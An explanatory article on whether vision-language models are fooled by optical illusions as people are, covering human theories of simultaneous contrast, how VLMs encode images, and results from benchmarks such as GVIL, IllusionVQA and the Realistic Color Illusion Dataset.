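# Optical illusions that fool vision-language models in the way they fool people

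## Simultaneous contrast, and how a model turns pixels into an answer

People see a grey square on a dark background as lighter than an identical square on a light background. Vision scientists call this simultaneous contrast, and a matching effect exists for colour. It is one of many optical illusions in which something near an object changes how the object looks. The object the viewer judges is the target (here, each grey square), and the surrounding element that changes how it looks is the inducer (here, the background).

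Vision-language models (VLMs), such as current versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, take an image and text as input and answer in text. When asked which of the two grey squares looks lighter, they often pick the one on the dark background, as people do, even though both squares have identical pixel values. The model may encode the image in a way that makes the two greys differ. It may also recall text about a famous illusion, or have learned how people tend to describe such pictures. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know something about why people see the effect and how a VLM processes an image.

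### Two accounts of the human effect

Scientists have argued since the nineteenth century about why people experience simultaneous contrast. Ernst Mach and Ewald Hering attributed it to interactions between neighbouring nerve cells, while Hermann von Helmholtz attributed it to an unconscious inference about the lighting. Blakeslee and McCourt (2015) trace both ideas through to present-day models in *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*.

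On the Mach-Hering account, a cell early in the visual system responds to light in a small central region, and light around that region weakens the response. The output is then roughly the value of the patch minus a fraction of the value of its surround. As an illustration, take pixel values from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a target of 128, backgrounds of 64 and 192, and a fraction of 0.2:

- on the dark background, 128 − 0.2 × 64 = 115.2
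- on the light background, 128 − 0.2 × 192 = 89.6

The same grey produces a stronger signal on the dark background. The weight of 0.2 is invented, and real cells are more complicated. For instance, a cell that responds to the middle of a large square gets no light from the background, so some versions of the account add a step that carries the difference inward from the edge.

Helmholtz started from the lighting. The light that reaches the eye from a surface (its luminance) is the share of light the surface reflects (its reflectance) multiplied by the amount of light that falls on it (the illumination). The eye receives only this product, so to work out the reflectance, the visual system has to estimate the illumination and divide by it. Suppose two patches both have a luminance of 40. If one lies in light of 100, its reflectance is 40 / 100 = 0.4, a mid-grey, and if the other lies in a shadow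 where the light is only 50, its reflectance is 40 / 50 = 0.8, which is close to white paint.

That division explains the best-known illusion in this field, Edward Adelson's 1995 checker-shadow figure, which shows a checkerboard partly in shadow. A dark check outside the shadow and a light check inside it are the same grey on the page, but hardly anyone can see them as equal. Adelson's laboratory, the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, attributes the effect to several cues. The shadow's soft edge and the visible object casting it both identify it as a shadow, so the visual system compensates for it. The check in shadow also has darker neighbours, which make it look lighter by comparison, so local contrast of the kind Mach and Hering had in mind plays a part. The laboratory considers the illusion a success of human vision, which is "not very good at being a physical light meter" because measuring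 light is not its purpose.

The evidence does not settle which account is right. In 2020 MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported experiments by Pawan Sinha and colleagues that favour an early, simple mechanism. They drew a cube with one face that seemed to be in shadow but had higher luminance than the other. If viewers estimated the illumination and divided by it, a grey dot on that face should have looked lighter than an identical dot on the other face. It looked darker, as it would if the visual system subtracted the surround. Using stereo glasses, they also found that the effect arises before the brain merges the images from the two eyes. They then tested nine children in India who had been blind from birth and had cataract surgery between the ages of 8 and 17. All nine showed simultaneous contrast within 48 hours of having their bandages removed, which left very little time to learn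 how shadows behave.

However, plain subtraction fails on other displays. In White's effect, grey bars that replace parts of the black stripes in a black-and-white grating look lighter than identical bars on the white stripes, even though the long sides of the lighter-looking bars touch white. *A Neurocomputational account of the role of contour facilitation in brightness perception* lists this among the cases that the surround's weakening effect, known as lateral inhibition, cannot explain. More elaborate filter models do predict it, as Akgün and Akleman (2026) point out in *An Evolutionary Hypothesis for White's Illusion*. Cues to lighting also matter. *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O’Brien-Cornsweet illusions* reports that simultaneous contrast grows stronger when a gradual change, like the edge of a shadow, replaces the hard step between the two backgrounds.

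Blakeslee and McCourt think that much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking observers different questions without noticing. They had four people match the same patches twice, once for brightness (how intense the light from the patch appears) and once for lightness (how pale the surface itself appears). The two matches agreed under even lighting but differed where a patch lay in a visible shadow or under a transparent overlay. So even for people, the size of the illusion in a figure like the checker-shadow depends on which judgment the experimenter asks for.

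Tests of VLMs repeatedly use two other figures, both about size. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because one has inward-pointing fins at its ends and the other has outward-pointing fins. In the Ebbinghaus figure, a circle surrounded by small circles looks larger than an equal circle surrounded by large ones.

### From pixels to words

A VLM has no retina, and whatever corresponds to contrast or lighting estimates in it must come from training. Its usual design has three parts, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists as a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The vision encoder turns pieces of the image into vectors, that is, lists of numbers. The connector, or projection, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the converted image vectors together with the question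 and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a simplified version of the notation that Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, use:

answer = LM( C(E(image)), T(question) )

Here E is the vision encoder, C is the connector, T is the step that turns the question into vectors, and LM is the language model. The language model receives the image only in the form that E and C pass on, not as pixels.

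The software may shrink a picture before the model processes it. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and images above a certain size are scaled down first. An image of 3840 by 2160 pixels shrinks to 2576 by 1449 for newer Claude models and to 1456 by 819 for older ones. Many OpenAI models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For GPT-6 Astra at the "high" detail setting, a 2048-by-2048 image shrinks to 1600 by 1600.

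Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels. If half of a new pixel covers a target of 128 and the other half covers a background of 64, its value will be about 96, a grey that appeared nowhere in the original. The middle of a large, flat target keeps its value of 128. Thin elements change more. At the older Claude limit, a stripe two pixels wide in that 3840-pixel image becomes less than one pixel wide. Lossy compression such as JPEG can add further errors before the upload.

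Resizing is irrelevant to many illusion tests, though. In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) showed two Claude models images measuring 1200 by 900 pixels. Each image takes up 43 × 33 = 1,419 patches, which is under Anthropic's limits for both older and newer models, so the images were processed at full size.

Cutting the image into patches matters in a similar way. A grey square 200 pixels wide contains at least 36 whole patches of 28 by 28 pixels that show only the target, wherever the square falls on the grid. A bar 20 pixels wide is too narrow to contain a whole patch, so every patch that touches it also includes some of the inducer, and the encoder has to separate the two.

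The encoder is the first stage that can lose an exact grey without blending pixels. Its output is large enough to preserve the value. LLaVA, an open VLM, uses an encoder called CLIP, which turns each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, or 588 numbers with three colour channels, into a vector of 1,024 numbers. But CLIP learned by matching images with captions, and few captions depend on whether a grey is 128 or 131. The encoder also lets patches exchange information. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes how this step, called self-attention, relates every patch to all the others from the start. By the end, the vector for a patch in the middle of the grey square can carry information about the background too. If a VLM's encoding of the picture contains anything like the human effect, one would expect to find it here.

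The connector then processes the image vectors. In LLaVA it keeps all 576 and lengthens each from 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, while in Qwen2.5-VL, another open model, it merges every four neighbouring patches into one, so that 576 vectors become 144. To test what survives this step, Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours (the images with the most similar vectors) before and after it. Roughly half of the neighbours changed for LLaVA and for a third model, Idefics2, and nearly 90% changed for Qwen2.5-VL. However, a connector can rearrange the information thoroughly and still leave it more usable for some purposes. When the researchers used the vectors to find photographs of the same bird species, the share of searches with a correct match among the first five results rose from 12% to 26% after Qwen2.5-VL's connector, but fell from 22% to 17% after LLaVA's. None of these tests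 measured whether the connector preserves a small difference between two greys.

Some models can tell coarse colours apart. In *CIVET* (2025), Qwen2-VL scored 97 to 100% on each of six basic colours when naming the colour of a single object, though one version of LLaVA-NeXT scored only 2% on cyan.

Information can also reach the language model and then go unused. Researchers check for this with a probe, a simple formula fitted to estimate some quantity from a model's internal vectors. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) applied probes to a small Qwen2.5-VL model and recovered one measure of the slant of a textured surface almost perfectly (an R² of 0.988, where 1 is perfect), even though VLMs fail when they have to report slant in words. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that VLMs match shapes and faces much better when these have familiar names, even where the internal vectors hold enough detail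 to match the nameless ones. A particular shade of grey has no everyday name, so a VLM that calls two equal greys different may have lost their values in the encoder, or it may have kept the values but not used them in its answer.

The language model was trained on a great deal of text, including explanations of the checker-shadow figure and what people say on first seeing it. This makes it the obvious source of recall, meaning an answer drawn from remembered text instead of from the image. The vision encoder, which processes the image first, can also hold knowledge about the world. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) turned photographs of 708 kinds of object into greyscale and tested whether a probe could still identify each object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana. Across five encoders, the best probes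 were right 40 to 44% of the time, against 14% for always guessing the most common colour. The encoder with the highest score, DINOv2, was trained on images without captions, so an encoder can learn the link between an object's shape and its colour without text.

Chen and colleagues then asked three small open VLMs what colour the object in the greyscale image was. The right answer was always grey, but the models gave it for only 15 to 23% of the objects. The researchers acknowledge that habits of wording may explain some of this. Even so, the result is a warning against reading a VLM's colour answers as a report of what is in the picture. It also means that signs of prior knowledge in an answer are not enough to show that the knowledge came from the language model.

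### Two questions about one picture

Whether a model has been fooled depends on the question. People typically see the square on the dark background as lighter, so the illusion answer is to pick that square. This is correct for an appearance question, which is about how the image looks ("Which square looks lighter?"). It is wrong for a physical question, which is about what is in the image ("Do the two squares have the same pixel values?").

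A question such as "Which square is lighter?" can refer to the actual pixel values or to how the squares look. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) describes a third possibility for pictures that show a scene, which is that the question refers to the objects depicted. Its example is an image of several cars at different distances, each covering the same area of the picture. Asked which car is the largest, one can answer that they are all the same size, which is true of the picture, or name the farthest car, since a distant car must be bigger to fill as much of the view as a near one. The checker-shadow figure has the same ambiguity. Its two checks are equal as pixels but different as paint, so a model that calls the shadowed check lighter might simply be describing the board. People do this too. *Adelson's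 Checker-shadow illusion*, an online demonstration of the figure, notes that a viewer asked "which is brighter" sensibly judges the material and ignores the shadow. Instructions have a similar influence in experiments on colour constancy, the tendency to see an object's colour as stable when the light changes. *Color constancy in real-world settings* reports more constancy when participants are asked to make two patches look cut from the same paper than when they are asked to make them appear the same.

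To remove the ambiguity, Shinozaki and colleagues used flat, abstract figures and told the viewer which kind of question was coming. They gave the same instructions to 52 people. For 37.5% of the illusion figures, the most common human answer to the physical question was still wrong, and colour figures accounted for many of these errors. A model that answered every physical question correctly would therefore differ from people, though users may want that accuracy from software that reads images.

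Appearance questions are harder to interpret. A VLM that says the square on the dark background looks lighter is correct, but its answer doesn't show whether it encodes the image in a way that resembles human vision or predicts what a person would say. An illusion answer to a physical question is an error whatever its source. Shinozaki and colleagues note that several earlier studies of VLMs did not separate the two kinds of question, which makes it hard to tell whether an illusion answer in those studies was a mistake.

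## GPT-4V and the first tests, 2023 to 2024

In April 2024 Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a computer engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, posted some of GPT-4V's answers about photographs under colour filters. GPT-4V was the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images. Newer models have since replaced it, but the problems in these early tests still affect later experiments.

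### Photographs under a colour filter

Papailiopoulos had been thinking about "the dress", a 2015 photograph that some people saw as white and gold and others as blue and black. According to Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?*, GPT-4V often named the colour a person would probably name, even where the pixels were a different colour. One picture showed sashimi under a blue filter. The fish still looks pink to people, and GPT-4V gave the same answer. Papailiopoulos had made the picture himself and never put it online, so it could not have been in the training data "unless openai has access to my photos", as he wrote in a post reproduced in Creative Bloq's *AI finds optical illusions just as mind-boggling as we do*.

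In the same post he described ChatGPT as "correctly identifying the relative and not actual RGB color". Its answer is correct for a question about the fish but would be wrong for one about the pixels.

Papailiopoulos first wondered whether ChatGPT cleaned up the image before the model processed it, which would have removed the filter. OpenAI told Scientific American by e-mail that it did not adjust the colour temperature or other features of the input. Papailiopoulos then suggested that the model had learned to judge colours by comparing the things in a picture with each other. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, agreed that this was possible and described the process as identifying an object and responding to how that type of object usually looks. He added that people's tendency to see colours this way is "almost surely the result of simple exposure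 to data".

That last step is a large one, because two systems can give the same answer for different reasons. The newly sighted children whom Sinha and colleagues tested also showed simultaneous contrast, a related effect, almost as soon as they could see. Papailiopoulos was more careful and said of his own pictures, "This was not a scientific study."

It helps to work through what a filter does to the numbers. As an illustration, halve every channel of a picture and add 127.5 to green and blue, which is the same as laying a half-transparent sheet of pure cyan over it. Then:

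- a red of (200, 40, 40) becomes (100, 147.5, 147.5)
- white, (255, 255, 255), becomes (127.5, 255, 255)

The red patch now has more green and blue than red, and on its own it would look blue-green. But suppose the photograph also contains a white plate. Dividing the patch by the plate, channel by channel, gives 100 / 127.5 = 0.78 for red and 147.5 / 255 = 0.58 for green and blue, so the result is reddish again. This applies Helmholtz's division from lightness perception to three channels instead of one.

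The division recovers only part of the colour. Before the filter, the same calculation would have given (0.78, 0.16, 0.16), a much stronger red. The difference comes from the 127.5 that the filter added, which division cannot remove. If the picture contains something black, its filtered value of (0, 127.5, 127.5) is the amount to subtract first. Green then becomes (147.5 − 127.5) / (255 − 127.5) = 0.16, as before the filter, and so does blue.

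Shapiro, Hedjar and colleagues (2018) did something similar in *Kitaoka's Tomato* with a real picture of a red tomato under a blue-green layer. They named the illusion after their co-author Akiyoshi Kitaoka, who also wrote the filter tool that Papailiopoulos used. A point on the tomato had the values (133, 168, 164), which is greenish, though people see it as red. When the researchers subtracted a heavily blurred copy of the picture and added a constant, the point became (163, 117, 122). Stretching each channel to fill its range instead made it (234, 81, 115). Both results are red, and neither operation requires knowing anything about tomatoes. Shapiro and colleagues don't claim that the visual system works exactly like this, and they note that their simple filters don't handle many versions of White's effect well.

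A VLM could learn such an operation. Its encoder compares patches of the image with each other, and the calculation runs in one direction from input to output, so it doesn't require the feedback loops that brains have and most VLMs lack. But GPT-4V could also have recognised the food and answered with its usual colour. The model could not have recalled the photograph, which was kept private, but its training data surely included a lot of text and pictures about sashimi. The greyscale photographs of Chen and colleagues raised the same problem. A better test would use an oddly coloured object, such as a slice of fish dyed green, under the same filter. A model should call the slice green if it compares colours within the picture, but pink if it relies on what it has learned about fish.

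A later, larger study of colour constancy, *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), tested 155 models, mostly on photographs and videos. Mean accuracy was 0.588 for colour constancy and 0.723 for shape constancy. In the researchers' regression, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) scored about 10 percentage points higher on colour, but size accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between models. The researchers leave open whether the models have learned to compensate for lighting or have merely seen enough similar pictures.

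### GVIL and the models that could not recognise two equal circles

In December 2023, a few months before the filter pictures, a group led from the University of Michigan presented a more systematic test, a benchmark called GVIL. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) started with 16 illusion images from the research literature and websites. They expanded these to 100 images of five types by editing features that don't affect the illusion, such as the colour of the circles in a figure about size.

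| Type | Example of what people see | Starting images | Final images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour constancy | A red ship still looks red under a blue filter | 3 | 6 |
| Colour assimilation | A circle seems to take on some of the colour of its neighbour | 5 | 34 |
| Colour contrast | A grey circle looks lighter or darker depending on its surroundings | 3 | 30 |
| Geometrical relativity | A circle looks larger among small circles (Ebbinghaus) | 3 | 20 |
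| Geometrical perspective | A figure looks taller when the background makes it seem farther away | 2 | 10 |

GVIL has four tasks. In the same-or-different task, the model compared two targets in an illusion and again in a control image, a copy without the inducers. If it answered "same" for the control image and "different" for the illusion, the researchers counted its answers as humanlike. If it answered "same" both times, they counted its answers as unaffected by the illusion. They set aside any pair of images in which the model called the control targets different, because it had misjudged them even without the illusion.

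The other tasks used wording that assumed the illusion had worked. The model had to choose which object a phrase like "the smaller orange ball" refers to, choose the right description for a given object, or draw a box around the object a phrase describes. Every figure came with a second image in which the inducers swapped places, reversing the illusion. The model scored only if it agreed with people on both images, so it couldn't get credit for always choosing the left-hand object.

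Zhang and colleagues tested twelve versions of four open models: OFA, Unified-IO, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. On the same-or-different task, the models' answers were humanlike for an average of 15.6% of the pairs and free of the illusion for 35.4%. They had to set aside the remaining half, mostly because the models could not tell that two identical objects were the same.

The 35.4% is not reliable evidence that the models reported the physical facts more often than people do, because a model that ignored the picture and always answered "same" would also appear free of the illusion. The larger LLaVA model changed from "same" to "different" in only 6 pairs and answered "same" both times in 195. It may have judged those targets accurately, or the picture may have had little influence on its answers.

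Scores on the two multiple-choice tasks were even lower. The best model agreed with people in 14.0% of cases when choosing an object and 11.2% when choosing a description. Random guessing would give the humanlike answer to both images about 25% of the time, so the models probably often repeated their first answer after the reversal. They also had no option to call the targets equal, so a low score is not evidence of accurate vision. Scores were higher for drawing boxes, where the largest Unified-IO model agreed with people in 44.5% of cases, well above chance. Zhang and colleagues could not explain why this task differed so much from the others.

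Agreement also varied with the type of illusion. Among the families' largest models, it was highest for perspective figures, reaching 75% on the box-drawing task according to Scientific American, and lowest for colour constancy. The low agreement on colour constancy is surprising given GPT-4V's answers about sashimi. The difference may arise because a ship, unlike sashimi, has no usual colour for a model to rely on. However, GPT-4V was not among the models in GVIL, and the ranking is based on very few pictures: ten perspective images made from two originals, and six colour-constancy images made from three.

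The finding that attracted the most interest was that larger models agreed with people more often. For OFA and Unified-IO, each tested in four sizes, the correlation between size and agreement was above 0.9 in six of eight comparisons. Only three of the eight were significant at the usual 5% level, which is not surprising with four data points each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at picking up patterns in data that people produced, including patterns that come from people's illusions. I think part of the result could also be explained by small models often failing to respond to the picture at all, since a model has to do that before it can agree with people on both a figure and its reversed image. LLaVA was an exception to the trend in the same-or-different task, where its humanlike pairs fell from 13 to 6 as model size increased.

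More direct evidence came from attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. When OFA had to find "the smaller orange ball" in an Ebbinghaus figure, it gave more weight to the ball that looks smaller to people, and this effect was stronger in larger versions of the model. Without the surrounding shapes, the weights were almost equal. The surroundings therefore influenced how OFA processed the picture, though less than a real difference in size, which shifted the weights further. Zhang and colleagues had checked the strength of the illusions only on themselves, so they had no human measurement to compare with these results.

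### IllusionVQA, where the fooled answer was the wrong one

*IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, March 2024) tested GPT-4V on 435 multiple-choice questions in 12 categories. Many of the categories have little to do with the effects in GVIL. They include impossible objects, hidden figures and confusing photographs of real scenes, as well as illusions of size, angle and colour. GPT-4V answered 58.85% of the questions correctly, or 62.99% with four solved examples in the prompt, while people answered 91.03% correctly.

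The results were different in the colour category, which has only 23 questions. The published percentages correspond to 16 correct answers for GPT-4V, 19 for GPT-4V with the examples, and 14 for people. The table adds some later results from the IllusionVQA leaderboard, with the colour percentages converted to numbers of questions.

| | All questions, no examples | All questions, four examples | Colour, no examples | Colour, four examples |
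|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.0% | – | 14 of 23 | – |
| GPT-4V | 58.9% | 63.0% | 16 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 67.1% | 12 of 23 | 18 of 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.1% | 66.4% | 15 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.0% | 71.7% | 11 of 23 | 17 of 23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51.3% | 52.9% | 4 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

People did badly on IllusionVQA's colour questions because the illusions worked on them. The researchers had told them to answer how things truly are, so the illusion answer counted as a mistake. GVIL gave credit for the illusion answer. High scores on GVIL and on IllusionVQA's colour questions therefore mean nearly opposite things, although summaries often put the two benchmarks side by side.

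A low score is harder to interpret. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered 4 of 23 questions correctly. It may have given the illusion answer as people do, only more often, or it may have been guessing. The questions had three to six options, so guessing would produce about 4 to 8 correct answers.

Wasi Ahmad, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that colour, size and angle may suit models because they are measurable quantities. I doubt that this is the main reason, given the effect of the solved examples. Four examples raised GPT-4o's score from 12 to 18 on colour, and from 46% to 93% on size. They can't have improved the vision encoder, which was the same in both runs. They may have shown the model what kind of answer was expected, for instance that the two things being compared in such puzzles are usually equal.

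Newer benchmarks have replaced IllusionVQA and use different pictures, so their scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. On *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), which mixes illusions with other visual anomalies, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 69.23%, while people scored 93.30%. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (2026) reports scores of 57.81% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.39% for GPT-5.5 on illusions of colour and background.

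### Why famous pictures could not settle it

In the spring of 2024, one could therefore cite the filtered photographs as evidence that GPT-4V was fooled like a person, or IllusionVQA as evidence that it was harder to fool than people. Differences in the questions may explain some of this disagreement. The source of the pictures was the other difficulty.

In a famous illusion, the two targets are nearly always equal but look different, and web pages that show the illusion usually explain both facts. A model could therefore give either the correct answer or the answer a fooled person would give from memory, so we can't tell from either answer whether it compared the targets in the image.

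Both benchmarks were open to the objection that models could answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues changed colours and positions, but an Ebbinghaus figure with green circles is still recognisable. Shahgir and colleagues took their images from the web and removed the ones that GPT-4V could already describe. This was sensible, but it dealt only with GPT-4V, and a model that fails to describe a picture unprompted may still remember something useful when it reads the question and the options.

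*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already given some evidence that recall mattered. It paired well-known images with edited copies in which the correct answer had changed. An edited illusion might contain two lines that really do differ in length, for example. GPT-4V recognised and named the famous illusions but failed on edited copies. One example used the Chubb illusion, in which the background changes how much contrast a textured patch seems to have. GPT-4V answered correctly about the original, then repeated that answer for an edited copy where it was wrong. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers charts, maps and other material, GPT-4V was right on 79.56% of the easier questions and 38.37% of those about edited images, where random answers scored about 39%.

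Guan and colleagues think GPT-4V tended to answer from memory instead of analysing the image. That is plausible for the Chubb example, but the model could also have repeated its answer because it didn't detect the edit. They attribute 21.86% of GPT-4V's errors to prior knowledge overriding the image and 46.17% to misreading it, with the rest mixed or uncertain.

Concern about memorisation grew as scores improved. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) notes that o4-mini, a later OpenAI model, scored 71.49% on IllusionVQA, and warns that models like it may have memorised the common illusions. By then researchers had begun to make new test images. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, put colour illusions into realistic scenes that no model could know as famous figures. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024) tested whether models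 report an illusion in pictures that only resemble one.

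## Nineteen thousand photorealistic colour illusions

Mao and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain illusion images to see how often it treated them as famous. For the pictures in IllusionVQA, 59.3% of its explanations contained phrases such as "well-known" or "famous". For simple drawings of rectangles, 84.2% contained words such as "typical" or "classic". In one example, GPT-4o named the checker-shadow figure and correctly answered that its two squares had the same pixel values. But when shown a generated picture of a skier with two patches of shadow in that same grey, it called one patch slightly darker.

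Mao and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore built the Realistic Color Illusion Dataset (RCID), whose illusions look like ordinary photographs. They presented it in June 2025 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. It contains 8,000 contrast images, 9,000 stripe images and 2,000 filter images. Half of the 19,000 images are illusions, and the other half are plain images, which people judge correctly. Plain images can still contain two different backgrounds, unlike control images.

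### Making the illusions

A contrast image starts as a drawing of two squares on a background that is darker on one side. A program picks a random colour for the background and another for the squares, then multiplies a colour's three channels by a brightness factor to make it darker or lighter. A background of (120, 140, 120), for example, becomes (72, 84, 72) on the dark side with a factor of 0.6 and (168, 196, 168) on the light side with a factor of 1.4. Both squares can keep the same colour, such as (110, 150, 110).

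An image generator then turns the drawing into a scene. Mao and colleagues used ControlNet, which makes a generator follow a given layout, and trained it on captioned photographs from the public MS COCO collection. They reduced each photograph to a grid of 10 by 10 cells, each filled with its average colour, and the generator learned to produce a realistic picture from the grid and the caption. Given a drawing and a randomly chosen caption, it might turn the two squares into stretches of wall on either side of a baseball player.

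The generator adds texture and shading to make the pictures realistic, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the two stretches of wall end up with equal pixels. Mao and colleagues describe the targets as identical but report no measurement of them in the finished pictures. If the generator made one wall slightly darker, a model that called it darker would be correct but would be marked wrong.

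Stripe images go through the same generator. Their drawings contain two regions where coloured stripes alternate with black ones, a layout related to White's effect. The program varies the direction, number and brightness of the stripes.

To make the filter images, the researchers chose photographs dominated by one colour, such as red, and laid a contrasting filter over them so that no pixel fell within the range of that colour. In one image, an athlete's uniform looks red to people, although its pixels are grey or yellowish green.

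GPT-4o wrote a question for each image. Mao and colleagues' project page includes questions about how the colours of the carrots in two columns compare and what colour a fire hydrant is. The researchers then added a phrase to each question to make it a physical question ("based on pixel values") or an appearance question ("based on human perception"). Contrast and stripe questions had three options (one side is darker, the other side is darker, or they are the same), while filter questions had none.

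### Five judges for every image

Because a picture designed as an illusion doesn't always fool people, the researchers recruited 241 people online, showed each of them 400 images, and collected five judgments per image. They kept an image as an illusion if most of its judges gave an answer that contradicted the pixel values. (The paper gives the threshold as "more than three" in one place and "at least 3" in another.) They classed an image as plain only if all five answers matched the pixel values.

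About 56% of the intended illusions passed this check. Another 24% fooled none of their judges and were relabelled as plain images, while 8% of the intended plain images turned out to be illusions. Without the judges, much of the dataset would have had the wrong label.

Agreement between the judges, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), rose from 0.648 to 0.806 after the selection. Some of that rise is automatic, since the selection removes images on which the judges were split. Only 21.6% of the remaining images fooled all five judges, so the "human" answer in RCID is a majority answer, and on many pictures one or two judges saw no illusion. This seems to matter little for the results, because the models' share of illusion answers rose by less than 5% when the researchers kept only the pictures that had fooled everyone.

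It is also unclear what the judges thought they were being asked. The published example of their screen shows a question about "the differences in color and shade" between two rock formations, with neither of the two phrases that the models received. A judge who called the athlete's uniform red may have meant the colour of the cloth rather than of the pixels, but RCID counts that judge as deceived.

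### Training the models to compare colours

Without further training, GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaVA scored only slightly above the 33.3% expected from guessing when they had to compare two colours, even on plain images. Most of them did well at naming an object's colour. The researchers suspect that ordinary training data contains few comparisons between colours.

If a model is close to guessing on plain images, we can learn very little from its errors on illusions. Mao and colleagues therefore concentrated on seven families of open models (LLaVA, InstructBLIP, CogVLM, InternVL2, Qwen2-VL, OFA and Unified-IO) and fine-tuned them only on plain images, using 6,000 simple drawings and 5,500 realistic pictures. The models could learn to find and compare the two regions without seeing an illusion during this fine-tuning.

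After fine-tuning, the models answered more than 75% of the questions about plain images correctly, but their accuracy on illusions was much lower. Many of the errors were the answers people give when the illusion fools them. Many others matched neither the human judgment nor the pixels.

Asking about pixel values rather than human perception made little difference to the models' answers. The fine-tuning may have caused this, so the result doesn't show that the models were unable to distinguish the two. The researchers had added "based on pixel values" to some training questions, "based on human perception" to others and neither phrase to the rest. On a plain image the correct answer is the same in all three cases, so the training encouraged the models to ignore the phrase. The two Claude models that Watanabe later tested without further fine-tuning did respond to the wording, and almost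 never gave the illusion answer when asked about the image's physical properties.

### Size, layout and similar colours

GVIL had suggested that larger models agree with people more often. Mao and colleagues repeated this comparison with OFA and Unified-IO, using contrast illusions and physical questions. In both families the share of illusion answers grew with model size, and Mao and colleagues also report that OFA's share of correct answers fell. The pictures were new, so recall of particular web images is unlikely to explain the trend. However, as in GVIL, the small models may have answered "same" too often, so the trend is convincing only if those models could also tell unequal colours apart.

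The researchers then varied the design of the illusions and compared people with LLaVA-1.5. Both were fooled more often when the two targets of a contrast illusion lay side by side than when one lay above the other. Horizontal and diagonal stripes fooled both more often than vertical stripes did, and adding stripes also increased the errors of both.

The colour of the targets mattered too. People and LLaVA-1.5 made the most errors when the targets were close in colour to their backgrounds, measured as the distance between the two colours in red, green and blue values. This is an interesting match, because the simplest version of the Mach-Hering account doesn't predict it. If the visual system subtracts a fifth of the background from a target of value T, then the difference between the two sides is

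(T − 0.2 × 64) − (T − 0.2 × 192) = 25.6

for backgrounds of 64 and 192. T cancels out, so the illusion should be equally strong for every target. A model that shares the dependence on T with people might therefore share something more specific than a tendency to be influenced by backgrounds.

But the model may make these errors simply because a target that resembles its background is hard to find. The published comparison counts errors, and a model that can't locate the wall will make them in both directions. The effect of adding stripes may also come from how the model divides up the picture. LLaVA-1.5 uses a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. If 6 coloured and 6 black stripes fill the width, each stripe is 28 pixels wide, or two patches. With 12 of each, every stripe is one patch wide, and unless the stripes line up with the grid, most patches will contain both colours. People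 have no such grid, so the same trend could have different causes in people and in the model.

### Training on both answers

Mao and colleagues then tried to teach LLaVA-1.5 to distinguish physical colour from apparent colour, which it had not done from the wording of the questions alone. They added 4,000 illusions to the training set (2,000 contrast, 1,500 stripe and 500 filter images) and paired each physical question with the answer that matched the pixels and each appearance question with the answer people give. They call this mixed training. The table gives the percentage of answers on the test-set illusions that matched the pixels and the percentage that matched human perception. The rest matched neither.

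| Illusion | Question | Pixel-true, before | Illusion answer, before | Pixel-true, after | Illusion answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Physical | 35.4 | 41.2 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
| Contrast | Appearance | 32.4 | 37.4 | 8.1 | 79.0 |
| Stripe | Physical | 30.3 | 35.2 | 84.5 | 9.8 |
| Stripe | Appearance | 28.3 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 76.7 |
| Filter | Physical | 20.0 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 24.3 |
| Filter | Appearance | 19.8 | 64.6 | 12.1 | 82.3 |

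Before the training, LLaVA-1.5 gave the illusion answer to 41.2% of the physical questions on contrast illusions, while guessing among the three options would produce about 33%. A better measure of human-like bias leaves out the answer "same" and counts how often the model chose the side that people choose. If the targets are equal, the 23.4% of answers that matched neither the illusion answer nor the correct one must have named the opposite side. The model then chose the human side in 41.2 / (41.2 + 23.4) = 64% of the answers that named a side, where 50% would mean no bias.

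For stripes the same calculation gives 35.2 / (35.2 + 34.5) = 51%. LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about most stripe illusions, but on physical questions only about half of its errors went in the human direction, as expected by chance. On appearance questions the figure is 55% for contrast and 56% for stripes. Among these results, only the filter images show a large human-like effect, and they were also the ones the models had done well on without fine-tuning. The paper calls this version of LLaVA-1.5 the base model but doesn't specify whether it had already been fine-tuned on plain images. If it had not, the scores near 33% may show only that it couldn't compare two colours.

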